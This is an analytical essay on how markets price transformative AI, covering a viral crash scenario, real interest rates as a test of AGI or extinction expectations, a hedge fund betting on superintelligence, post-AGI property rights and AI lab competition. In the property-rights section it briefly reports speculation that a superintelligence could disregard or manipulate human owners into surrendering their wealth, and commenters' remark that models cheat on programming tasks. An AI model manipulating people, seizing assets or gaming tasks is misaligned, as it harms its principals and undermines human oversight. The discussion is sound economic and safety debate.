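In February 2026 investors had to think about disruption. Early in the month the AI executive Matt Shumer published an essay urging white-collar workers to be afraid, and it got 85 million views on X, according to Fortune (2026). Software shares were already falling when Citrini Research, a small investment-research firm, published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) on February 22.

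Citrini Research wrote a fictional memo dated June 2028 and labeled it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI, which then improves enough to allow more layoffs. The laid-off workers spend less, so the companies that sell to them cut costs by buying more AI. Software companies default on their loans, the losses reach life insurers, and people begin to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak.

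The next day the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by more than 800 points. Only 27% of stocks rose, according to TheStreet Pro, and the selling was heaviest in software, payments and delivery companies. DoorDash, American Express and the investment firm KKR, which all suffer in the story, also fell. Allwork.Space's *10% Unemployment by 2028?* (2026) reports a 30% fall in an index of software shares.

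At first, this looks like good evidence of investors' ignorance. Krugman pointed out in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the memo contained opinion but no news. If investors had already thought through what AI might do to DoorDash, a story about it should not have moved the share price.

But the memo coincided with other events. Krugman mentioned a Supreme Court ruling against President Trump's tariffs, the new tariffs that followed, and fears of an attack on Iran. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* adds the recent launch of an Anthropic tool, which was real news about AI. Nobody can say how much of the fall the memo caused. Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which also reached a nervous audience. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal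 a nervous market* (2026) describes the memo's effect as brief.

That day, investors moved into safe havens that included retailers, drug companies and Apple, according to TheStreet Pro. In Citrini's story, well-paid people lose their jobs and stop shopping, which should hurt retailers. Investors who sold DoorDash and bought retailers had accepted that AI could ruin certain companies, but they were not preparing for mass unemployment.

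Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight, described in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Flight noted that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that new technologies usually spread slowly at first and level off later. He argued that if companies tried to automate office work all at once, their demand for computing would push up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. Cheaper production would also lower prices, and the owners of AI would spend or invest their profits, so total spending need not collapse.

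Krugman agreed on the last point, but said that losers with large debts might cut their spending sharply. Flight's point about computing is weaker over a longer period, because the companies now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers are trying to remove that limit.

Kedrosky offered a less dramatic possibility, a repeat of the "Engels' pause". The term, named after Friedrich Engels, refers to a period in late 18th- and early 19th-century Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated. A repeat would be bad for workers but good for profits, so it would give shareholders no reason to sell.

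Even in Citrini's scenario, AI investors do not lose everything. The owners of computing power grow much richer, at least until politicians propose giving the public a claim on their returns, and the memo ends by saying that "repricing is not the same as collapse". The scenario that frightened the market therefore consists mostly of displacement, though politicians in it discuss some reordering.

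Warnings of collapse had no comparable effect. Peck found that the Anthropic insiders' statements didn't particularly worry AI investors. Buyers later pushed up the company's shares on their first day despite the warnings in its prospectus. These investors may not believe the warnings, or they may believe them and see nothing useful to do about them. Selling DoorDash shares protects an investor if AI destroys DoorDash, but selling Anthropic shares to buy government bonds or gold doesn't protect anyone from human extinction. Share prices can therefore show what investors think about displacement, but they show very little about what investors think about collapse, for which interest rates are a better guide.

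### Investors who forecast the upheaval

Some investors predict the upheaval themselves, so neither ignorance nor disbelief can explain why they invest. Citrini Research had built its reputation partly by picking AI investments early, and it opened its memo by asking what would happen if its optimism about AI "continues to be right". Alap Shah, who suggested the idea for the memo, runs an investment firm, Lotus Technology Management. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligence soon, runs a fund that bets on AI. Anthropic's backers have said they expect AI to change the world more than the steam engine did.

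Most people who own AI shares have never published a forecast of any kind, so investors who have publicly predicted disruption are a small minority. But Anthropic's backers gave the company new money when it was still private, while most index-fund savers have only bought existing shares from other investors.

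## Doubts about timing and plans to sell first

Investors who forecast an upheaval can still expect to profit if they get their money out before it arrives, which would make premise 3 false for them. They may think the upheaval is so far off that a company will earn decades of ordinary profits first. Or they may think they will have sold their shares by then, however soon it comes. The timing of the upheaval depends on AI, but selling before it depends mostly on whether other investors will buy the shares.

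Investors can hold either belief without the other. A 30-year-old saving for retirement in an index fund may expect AGI in 2050 and have no plan to sell before then, while a hedge fund manager may expect it in 2028 and plan to sell by 2027.

### How much of a share's value lies far ahead

Investors value a share by the future profits they expect from it, and they count later profits for less. How much less depends on their required return, the minimum yearly return they would accept for the risk. For someone who requires 8%, $108 a year from now is worth $100 today.

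Suppose a company's profits grow by 4% a year forever and all go to shareholders. At a required return of 8%, each year's profit is worth 1.04/1.08, or about 96%, as much today as the previous year's. Profits after year ten therefore make up (1.04/1.08)^10, or about 69%, of the company's present value, and a shareholder who expected to lose everything at the end of year ten would be giving up that share. At a required return of 25%, the share is (1.04/1.25)^10, or about 16%.

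| Shares become worthless after | Value lost at 8% | Value lost at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 93% | 69% |
| 5 years | 83% | 40% |
| 10 years | 69% | 16% |
| 20 years | 47% | 3% |
| 30 years | 32% | 0.4% |

A distant upheaval should therefore worry venture investors much less than long-term shareholders. Venture investors already expect many of the young companies they back to fail, so one more possible cause of failure adds little to their risk. They look for returns of 25% or so to make up for those failures. Someone who wanted 8% from a safe company would want about 25% from one with a 14% chance of becoming worthless each year.

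The table understates how much of an AI company's value comes from profits after year ten, because it assumes steady profits from the start. Anthropic made an operating loss as recently as the third quarter of 2026. If a company's profits begin only in year six, the share of its value from after year ten rises to 83% at a required return of 8%, and to 40% at 25%.

Patient shareholders have reason to worry unless the collapse is several decades away. At a discount rate of 8%, even a collapse in thirty years would remove about a third of the shares' value. Buyers in Anthropic's IPO had little reason to count on such a delay, since the company had told them that AI might very soon begin to speed up its own development dramatically.

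### Finding a buyer

The 16% figure is also misleading for most venture funds, because it applies to an investor who holds the shares and collects the profits. A venture fund makes nearly all its money by selling its shares, and the sale price depends on the profits the buyer expects afterwards. The fund's returns therefore depend on the same distant profits that seemed not to matter to it.

Suppose everyone knows that the shares will become worthless at the end of year twelve. A fund that sells at the end of year ten can offer its buyer only two years of profits, which at a required return of 8% are worth about 7% of what the shares would fetch if the profits went on forever. Anyone buying the shares today can work this out too, so today's price already excludes any profits after year twelve, and the fund gains nothing by selling early.

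An investor who wants to escape the loss needs to find a buyer who disagrees about the upheaval, hasn't thought about it, or plans to sell to someone else in turn. Buyers who disagree are probably easy to find, since few fund managers seem to worry about AGI, and index funds buy without forming a view. If early investors get out this way, the loss falls on people saving for their pensions. Investors as a group can't sell first, even though any one of them can, because someone always owns each share.

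Economists have studied investors who buy an asset they believe is overpriced and hope to sell it before the price falls. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier asked why professional traders do not sell as soon as they recognize a bubble. In their model, enthusiastic buyers push the price above the asset's worth. Professionals discover this one after another, and none knows how many others found out earlier. The bubble bursts once enough of them have sold. Anyone who sells at once misses the remaining gains, so each professional waits, and the bubble can keep growing long after all of them know about it.

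Roughly, a trader should hold shares as long as the extra yearly return from holding them exceeds the yearly chance of a crash multiplied by the fraction of the price a crash would destroy. If AI shares earn 20 percentage points a year more than other investments and a crash would halve their price, the trader should hold until the chance of a crash reaches about 40% a year, or 20% if a crash would make the shares worthless.

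Some investors have managed to sell before prices fell. Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004) that hedge funds held many technology shares during the dot-com boom and tended to cut their holdings of a company before its price collapsed. Other investors tried and failed, including George Soros's Quantum Fund, which was still buying technology shares close to the peak and lost heavily in the spring of 2000.

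The comparison with bubbles does not hold for the worst outcomes. People who sold dot-com shares in time kept dollars they could still spend afterwards. Selling would work equally well before a displacement that ruined one AI company and enriched its rivals. It might work before a reordering, if the government took over the laboratories but left bank accounts alone. Selling before a collapse would help only people who also spent the money in time.

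### What interest rates would show

If many people expected a collapse and started spending their savings, there would be less money to lend and interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this reasoning in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to test what investors expect from AI.

They considered two extreme outcomes. In one, AI does what people want and the world economy grows by more than 30% a year. In the other, AI causes human extinction. Expecting either outcome gives people less reason to save, because extra savings would be of little use to them if they were already rich and no use if they were dead. Borrowers must therefore offer a higher real interest rate (the rate minus expected inflation) to persuade them to lend.

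In its simplest form, the relationship is

r = time preference + extinction risk + γ × growth

Here *r* is the real interest rate. Time preference measures how much people prefer having things sooner, apart from any change in their wealth. Extinction risk is the yearly chance of extinction, and growth is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to people once their consumption doubles.

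With a time preference of 1%, a γ of 1, no extinction risk and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 1% + 0 + 2% = 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 2% but the annual extinction risk is 5%, the rate is 8%.

Economists disagree about γ, and Chow and colleagues mention a range of about 0.5 to 5. Even at 0.5, growth of 30% would mean a real interest rate of 16%. A distant upheaval could also affect long-term bonds. If people expected twenty ordinary years followed by ten years of 30% growth, a 30-year bond should pay the average of the yearly rates, about 12%.

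Actual bonds pay far less than that. The American government sells Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate. The 10-year yield was 2.91% on December 2, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and slightly higher a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The 30-year yield averaged 2.66% in April (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). These yields are close to the 3% that the formula gives for an ordinary economy with no extinction risk.

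In the forum post that introduced the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. Real interest rates have risen since then. Halperin said in March 2026 that the 30-year rate was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thought we could learn little from rates about whether growth would reach 5%, but that markets were clearly not expecting 30% growth soon.

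### How much the test can tell us

The test detects confidence much more easily than worry. Suppose bondholders see a 20% chance that, before a 30-year bond pays out, AI will either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that another dollar hardly matters. The bond is worth almost nothing to them in those cases, so they will pay about 20% less for it. Over thirty years, that adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly interest rate. If bondholders accepted Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, and expected it to happen within thirty years, the rate would rise by 0.4 to 1.0 points. The 5% yearly risk in the earlier example had a much larger effect because it compounds to a 79% chance of extinction over thirty years.

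Other causes can easily hide a change of less than one point. Halperin estimated that long-term rates had risen about 3.5 points since the worst of the pandemic, probably because of inflation and the central bank's response to it. The formula would still have given about 3% in 2021, when real yields were below zero, so its close match with today's yields may be luck. Current rates are good evidence that bondholders as a group are not sure of explosive growth or extinction in the next thirty years. But these rates don't rule out that most bondholders accept premise 2, which is only that AI *may well* upend the economic order.

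Also, even a confident forecast of fast growth might not raise interest rates, because people save more when they are less certain about the future, and AI could make the future very uncertain. With γ at 1, the formula subtracts half the variance of growth from the rate. Average growth of 5% would normally give a rate of 6%. It would take an enormous standard deviation, 25 percentage points, to lower that to about 2.9%, almost exactly today's yield. A standard deviation of 10 points would lower the rate by only half a point.

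Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". It matters, for instance, whether people get more of what they already have or things nobody could buy before. Someone with ten cars gains little from an eleventh, but might pay almost anything for a new drug that adds twenty healthy years. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep extra money valuable however rich people became, and that this would remove the link between growth and interest rates. Something similar would happen if people cared mostly about how they compare with their neighbors. Neither possibility changes the prediction for interest rates if people expect extinction.

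Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, argues that the people who set bond prices may not gain from AI. In the model summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labor. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero, and shares earn over 20 percentage points more than safe assets. Shareholders get much richer, while people who live on wages fear for their income and buy safe bonds. People might also save more to own a larger part of the economy once AI arrives.

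Maresca's result seriously weakens the argument that low rates prove AGI is far away. It does little to weaken the same argument about extinction, since a worker who expects to be dead has no use for bonds either. The formula already allows for survival, which answers the objection that many people would keep saving in case they lived. The 5% extinction risk in the example leaves a 95% chance each year that savings will be useful, which is why it adds only five points to the rate.

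### What happened when new models came out

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how yields changed when investors learned something new about AI. They measured government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

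Bond yields fell around the releases of impressive AI models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if AI progress makes investors expect faster growth or extinction. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

Other events in those three years could also have affected yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. After they corrected for the number of different bonds tested, random dates gave results this strong about 4% of the time for the three weeks on either side of a release, but 13% of the time for six weeks on either side. They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters there expected general AI sooner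 after 17 of the releases and later after the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases after which they expected it sooner.

The simplest economic model can explain this only if, strangely, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability. For the probability to fall that far, investors would have had to put it at 2.9% a year or more to begin with. Few bond traders seem likely to have done so before they had heard of ChatGPT.

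Andrews and Farboodi also find these numbers surprisingly large, and consider several other explanations. Maresca's model could explain the fall in yields, since good news for AI could be bad news for the people who buy bonds. AI might also enrich wealthy households, which save a large part of any gain. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue that falling yields need not mean lower hopes for growth, and suggest that AI could make government bonds safer by strengthening the government's finances. If that were the main reason, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price.

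The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price did not move consistently either. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended the study to models that anyone can download and found that yields rose around those releases. None of the explanations so far accounts neatly for all of these results.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their results suggest that bond traders pay attention to AI, but traders who expected only moderate displacement could also have reason to buy bonds when a better model came out, for example because they thought it would hold down wages and prices.

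Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, found no support for the idea that interest rates have risen since 2020 because investors have come to believe in AGI. They studied the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had faded. By many estimates, it has risen by about a percentage point in the United States. It fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around AI releases, so the rise must have happened at other times. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise. Investors may also learn about AI on days when nobody releases a model, and this method would not capture the effect on rates.

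Yields rose further in 2026. In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) found that most of the increase in 10-year yields between February and September came from real yields rather than expected inflation. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models and attributed much of the year's increase to expected future short-term rates, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026).

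AI may have helped raise interest rates in a more ordinary way. Halperin pointed out that companies such as Meta were borrowing tens of billions of dollars to build data centers, which pushes up rates whether or not anyone expects AGI. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan wrote that most investors saw a recession as a distant prospect, largely because of the AI surge, and that more than 60% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected the 30-year yield to pass 6% within a year. Those managers were predicting higher borrowing costs in a booming economy, which has little to do with premise 2.

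### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Some investors think that markets are wrong about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner started his hedge fund, Situational Awareness, in November 2024 with just over $100 million. By early 2026 it had more than $4 billion, and by June about ten times that, according to Faisal's *AI Is Now Building Itself* (2026).

In a 167-page letter to investors dated November 24, 2026, Aschenbrenner predicted full superintelligence in 2028. His argument depends on AI doing a growing share of AI research. He expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, according to *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He admitted in the letter that he had assumed the curve behind those dates rather than fitted it to data. He also argued that Wall Street was making the aggressive bet, because share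 prices allowed for only 0.3 to 0.6 times a normal year's progress.

Much of what people now own would lose its value in this forecast. More than 400 of the S&P 500 companies could turn out to have only limited value, according to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, published by Tencent's technology desk. Landymore (2026) quotes some of the other predictions in a very unfriendly article, *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*. Long-term bonds would become worthless, and so would gold if AI made asteroid mining possible in the early 2030s. Real estate would lose value because robots could build anything anywhere. Even Nvidia could not survive "in its current form for more than a few years". Aschenbrenner wrote that 2027 "might be the last year that feels vaguely normal".

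The prediction about bonds fits the interest-rate test. If the rate on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 3% to 12%, its price would fall by more than 90%. Anyone who was sure of this could bet against such bonds now, but would make a large profit only once other traders changed their minds.

Aschenbrenner's strategy is to own whatever should earn the most between now and the upheaval. The fund's biggest private investment was Anthropic. The fund first invested in early 2025, and the stake has since gained about 14.8 times its original value, according to 凤凰网. Aschenbrenner compares the leading laboratories to makers of jet engines, which can charge high prices because so few companies can build them. The fund has also bet on businesses that AI developers depend on, including the memory-chip makers SK Hynix, Kioxia and SanDisk, the power company Bloom Energy, and the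 computing supplier Fluidstack.

In the letter, Aschenbrenner forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will together have yearly revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October 2026, and professional investors typically expected it to reach $120 billion to $200 billion by the end of 2027. If he is right, the fund could make most of its money before superintelligence arrives, and the value of the shares in 2035 would matter less.

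Aschenbrenner accepts premise 2 but rejects premise 3, at least for shares in the right companies. In this forecast, most assets lose their value, but a few companies still collect a trillion dollars in revenue and their owners get paid. That is mostly displacement, on an enormous scale. Landymore mentions reports that Aschenbrenner is saving up to buy entire galaxies, which would require property rights to last long after superintelligence arrives.

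The strategy nearly failed in July 2026 because of the fund's debt, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The fund had borrowed money to buy AI shares, which magnified its losses when prices fell. According to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026), the fund's lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell most of its publicly traded shares to the investment firm Citadel. *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund lost 67% that month and 65% over the whole third quarter. It was still up 88.5% for the year to September.

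By those two figures, $100 invested at the start of January had grown to about $539 by the end of June and shrunk to about $189 by the end of September. Someone who backed the same forecast with $100 at the end of June had $35 left. According to 凤凰网, Elon Musk first mocked the letter, then wrote that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and robots, but that the timing of investments mattered enormously on such a volatile curve.

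Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing and suspended bets against shares, and says he is hiring an experienced chief risk officer. He told investors that the fund would accept "volatility" but never again "existential risk", meaning a risk to the fund's survival. Another fall in AI shares could still cost investors a great deal, but without loans, no lender could force the fund to sell when prices are lowest.

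## What a share in an AI company would be worth afterwards

An investor who doesn't sell in time will still own AI shares during and after the upheaval. Their value will depend on whether ownership is still respected and whether AI companies in particular keep the gains. People often treat these as one question when they argue about premise 3, but capital could matter enormously after AGI and an investor could still lose everything by owning the wrong company.

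### Why ownership might matter more

Money will probably still matter after AGI, despite the common claim that it won't. However productive AI makes the economy, energy, land and computing power will be limited at any one time, and people will want more than there is. Unless a single AI plans the whole economy, people will probably still use prices to allocate these resources, so whoever owns more will be able to buy more.

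Money would also buy results more reliably. At present, results depend on talented people, who are hard to recognize and may not want the job. Jeff Bezos was already a billionaire when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, yet SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded two years later, has achieved far more. Once AI can do the work of the best engineers, anyone who can pay for the computing can run a thousand copies of it. Workers would lose their bargaining power because owners would no longer need them.

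In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel work out what full automation would do to incomes. In rich countries, owners of capital have historically received 20% to 40% of national income, and workers the rest. The owners' share has stayed in that range because machines need people to use them. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as owners accumulate machines, each machine earns less and wages rise. If robots can do every job, including building more robots, extra machines stay useful however many there are, and the owners' share approaches 100%.

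The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a 100% share for owners is an extreme case. Either machines would have to replace people perfectly at every task, or the return on capital would have to stay high forever, no matter how much capital there is. He finds it plausible that the owners' share will rise, but it could settle at 60% or 70%. Fast progress also costs owners money by making their equipment obsolete. If a $100 chip earns $50 a year but loses $40 of its value when a better one comes out, its owner has made only $10.

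Shareholders as a group would do well at either 70% or 100%, though they might not at every moment. Trammell and Patel expect the dividends from a broad share fund to rise, but add that share prices may fall. Under the interest-rate formula given earlier, with a time preference of 1% and a γ of 2, the rate is 5% if the economy grows by 2% a year and 61% if it grows by 30%. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, a share is worth about 33 times its yearly dividend in the slow economy and about three times in the fast one. An investor who kept their shares and collected dividends growing by 30% a year would soon be ahead, but one who had to sell just as growth took off could lose heavily.

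Even if money kept its purchasing power, extra wealth could matter less to shareholders who were already rich, because doubling a vast fortune would hardly improve their lives. It would matter more to those who wanted to give it away, or to outbid others for things that nobody can make more of, such as a particular beach. Investors have little reason to fear that their returns will lose value in this way, since it would happen only if they were already rich.

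### Who would enforce the claim

Trammell and Patel take for granted that property rights survive. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dos Capital* that their conclusion is "basic math" given their assumptions, but that several of these were unstated. They include that humans survive, continue to own most of the capital, and manage it sensibly among far better minds, and that their claims are respected however large they grow. Mowshowitz finds this combination absurd. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

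Property has always depended on somebody's willingness to use force. The Aztecs were rich but had weaker weapons than the Spanish, who took their gold. The forum post *on owning galaxies* applies this history to superintelligence. An AI that could defeat every army would not need to honor shareholders' claims, and if it preferred to stay within the law, it could probably talk the owners into signing everything away. The post adds that shareholders could lose out even in a future that goes well, because an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when its makers switched it on.

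In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes giving AI systems property of their own, so that they have a stake in the legal system and a reason not to undermine it. If AIs took everything from humans, he argues, each would have to worry that its own property could be taken next. In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that humans could live entirely on investment income, even if AIs had no use for their labor, because seizing human assets might damage capital markets in general.

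The historical evidence for this is mixed. Mowshowitz points out that powerful groups have often taken the property of weaker ones while respecting each other's. American courts, for example, enforced settlers' titles to land that the government had taken from Native Americans, and the land market did not collapse. He adds that AIs would invest better than humans, so if they could own capital, they would end up with nearly all of it anyway. This is less worrying for an investor who only wants a good return, since shareholders can grow richer even if AIs grow richer faster.

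In a comment on *on owning galaxies*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that money could keep its value. AI companies already train their models to follow a written specification, which is roughly to serve users, obey the law and defer to the company. If this training keeps working up to superintelligence, he argued, the AIs would help existing governments and companies carry on, and nobody would have time to redesign the economy during the transition. Alexander offered this as one of many possible futures. Others in the discussion replied that models still cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they have learned to follow the specification only in some situations.

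Even an obedient AI might not protect shareholders, because it could obey somebody else. Shareholders control a company mostly by electing its board, which can dismiss the chief executive. A chief executive who personally controlled a superintelligence might refuse to leave. Alexander thinks this would be hard to arrange, since the alignment team would have to cooperate and everyone else would have to fail to notice. But a small committee of executives and officials could take control more openly, and it would have little need for people who own shares through index funds.

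Alexander doubts that anyone's long-term fortunes will depend on the shares they hold now. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes the futures in which a few oligarchs own everything as a "tiny shoreline" between two much larger sets of futures, one of annihilation and the other of plenty.

Ownership could also fail less dramatically, through fraud. A modern share is an entry in a database. If AI makes it easy to fake documents, voices and video, and to break into computers, a thief could move the shares and the owner might have no convincing proof of the theft. Some banks have accepted a customer's recorded voice as proof of identity, which now looks unsafe. But people traded for centuries even though anyone could lie in writing, and brokers and registrars would have a strong incentive to find slower methods that still worked, such as paper records and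 meetings in person. Fraud would probably make shares more expensive to own, but it would end ownership only if the record keepers stopped functioning.

### Owning yesterday's assets

Property rights can also survive without doing existing owners much good. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of Europe's wealth and dominated its politics. They had the money to fund the new factories and railways, but within a century or two they had become minor players, often without any revolution, because the fastest growth came from kinds of capital they did not own. Many industrialists started with a small loan and a single factory and expanded by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in.

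Investors today can spread their money more widely than a duke could, but some assets are still closed to most of them. Trammell and Patel report that private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Ordinary savers mostly cannot buy shares in those companies, and many of the fastest-growing companies are private while they grow. Anthropic has since gone public, but only after its early backers had multiplied their money. Houses may do even worse, because a cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to building robots, and houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

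But owners can get richer even as newcomers reduce their share of the world's wealth. Suppose that each time the world's wealth doubles, today's owners receive only half their proportional share of the new wealth, and newcomers take the rest. After ten doublings, total wealth would be 1,024 times larger. Today's owners would hold less than 6% of it, but they would be about 58 times richer than before. An investor who wanted a return would have done very well, even though one who wanted to run the economy would be disappointed. The decline of the aristocracy is therefore better evidence about power than about premise 3.

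### Who would keep the gains

Besides the problems that affect capital in general, owners of AI companies face another, which is that an invention can benefit the world greatly while earning its inventor very little. Economists call the part of a technology's benefit that its owners receive as profit "value capture."

Suppose an AI can review a contract using $1 of computing, and the review is worth $1,000 to the client. A company with the only such AI could charge nearly $1,000. If two companies offer equally good reviews, each can win the other's customers by cutting its price, until the price is close to $1 and clients keep about $999 of the value.

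Inventors usually end up closer to the second case. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy had kept only about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations since 1948. If AI added $50 trillion a year to the world economy, the same share would still be $1.1 trillion in yearly profit. The other $48.9 trillion would go to users, including the investors themselves.

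AI that improves itself could make competition between AI laboratories fiercer. Leading laboratories buy similar chips and train on similar data, so they differ mostly in their software and their researchers' ideas. If AI takes over the research, each laboratory's AI will search for the best methods, and they may all find much the same ones. The laboratories would then be selling nearly identical products, and competition would push their profit margins toward zero. The owners of the land, minerals and power plants that every laboratory needs would gain far more.

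There are several ways a laboratory could escape this.

An AI company might reach AGI first. A monopoly on AGI for three to six months could plausibly earn hundreds of billions of dollars, although investors who paid Anthropic's May valuation need even more than that. The company might also have data that nobody else has, such as years of feedback from its users. Bloomberg, for example, earns a comfortable margin by selling data to hedge funds that compete ruthlessly with one another. Or the company might stop selling its best AI and use it instead, for example by running its own law firm rather than reviewing contracts for other firms.

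AI companies also can't keep selling at cost if the product needs constant reinvestment. A laboratory that charged only what it costs to run a model would have no money left to train the next one. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, according to *The Commanding Heights* (Manidis and Roberts, 2026). Most competitors would therefore have to give up eventually, and the few that remained could raise their prices, much as Aschenbrenner expects.

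Manidis and Roberts nevertheless expect the largest fortunes to go elsewhere because, they write, new frontier models become commodities within months. Johannes Gutenberg went insolvent after he brought printing to Europe, and people who had never built a locomotive made the great railroad fortunes. Manidis and Roberts think lasting wealth will go to whoever controls the scarce positions that AI must pass through before it is useful. They call these the commanding heights, a phrase Lenin used in 1922 for the vital industries the Soviet state still held.

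If they are right, even investors who accept everything the laboratories say about AI are buying the wrong shares. The right ones are hard to name in advance. Chips look scarce now, but Astral Codex Ten points out that Nvidia's work is purely intellectual, so a superintelligence could replace it. Factories or electricity might become scarce next. Land and other natural resources look safest, but Trammell and Patel note that their owners receive only about 5% of the world's income. They expect that share to stay low for a long time and to approach 100% only once robot factories and solar panels fill the planet.

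Given the same uncertainty, Alexander thought index funds were a safer way to share in the growth than AI companies, because the computer revolution did not make IBM's shareholders especially rich and the internet did not make Yahoo's especially rich either. Broad funds have gaps, as the landowners' history suggests, but investors in them do not have to guess which company will win.

### How close the competition is

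The best current evidence on how much of AI's value its developers can capture comes from open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone with enough computing power can run the models. If free models quickly match the best paid ones, a laboratory has little time to charge for having a better model.

Open-weight models do follow closed ones quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368. Several earlier open-weight models were two to six months behind at release. Epoch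 AI, a research group that uses a different index, found an average delay of four months in the first part of 2026.

These figures may make open models look better than they are. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public tests but eight to ten months behind on those whose questions are secret. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have stronger models they have not released.

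AI companies also compete on price. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charged half as much as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5, although independent testers scored Moonshot's model 55 and Anthropic's 58. Customers who did not mind the three-point difference could halve their bill by switching. Once Moonshot had published the weights, other companies could offer the same model and compete with Moonshot on price.

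So far, however, customers have kept paying for the best models, as Anthropic's revenue shows. The newsletter Interconnects attributes this to changes in what people use AI for. Once an open model can do a task, the price of that task collapses, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable, and open models remain "in a state of perpetual catch-up". On this account, a laboratory keeps making a profit only while it has new abilities to sell.

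A delay of about three months may therefore be enough for now. At Anthropic's October rate of $81 billion a year, three months bring in about $20 billion in revenue. The value of the delay after AGI would depend on how fast AI improves. If progress became ten times faster and competitors stayed 93 days behind, the gap in ability would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and customers might pay almost anything for the more capable models. If progress instead slowed near some limit, open models would catch up and the margin would disappear. The argument that the laboratories' methods will converge is strongest in this second case.

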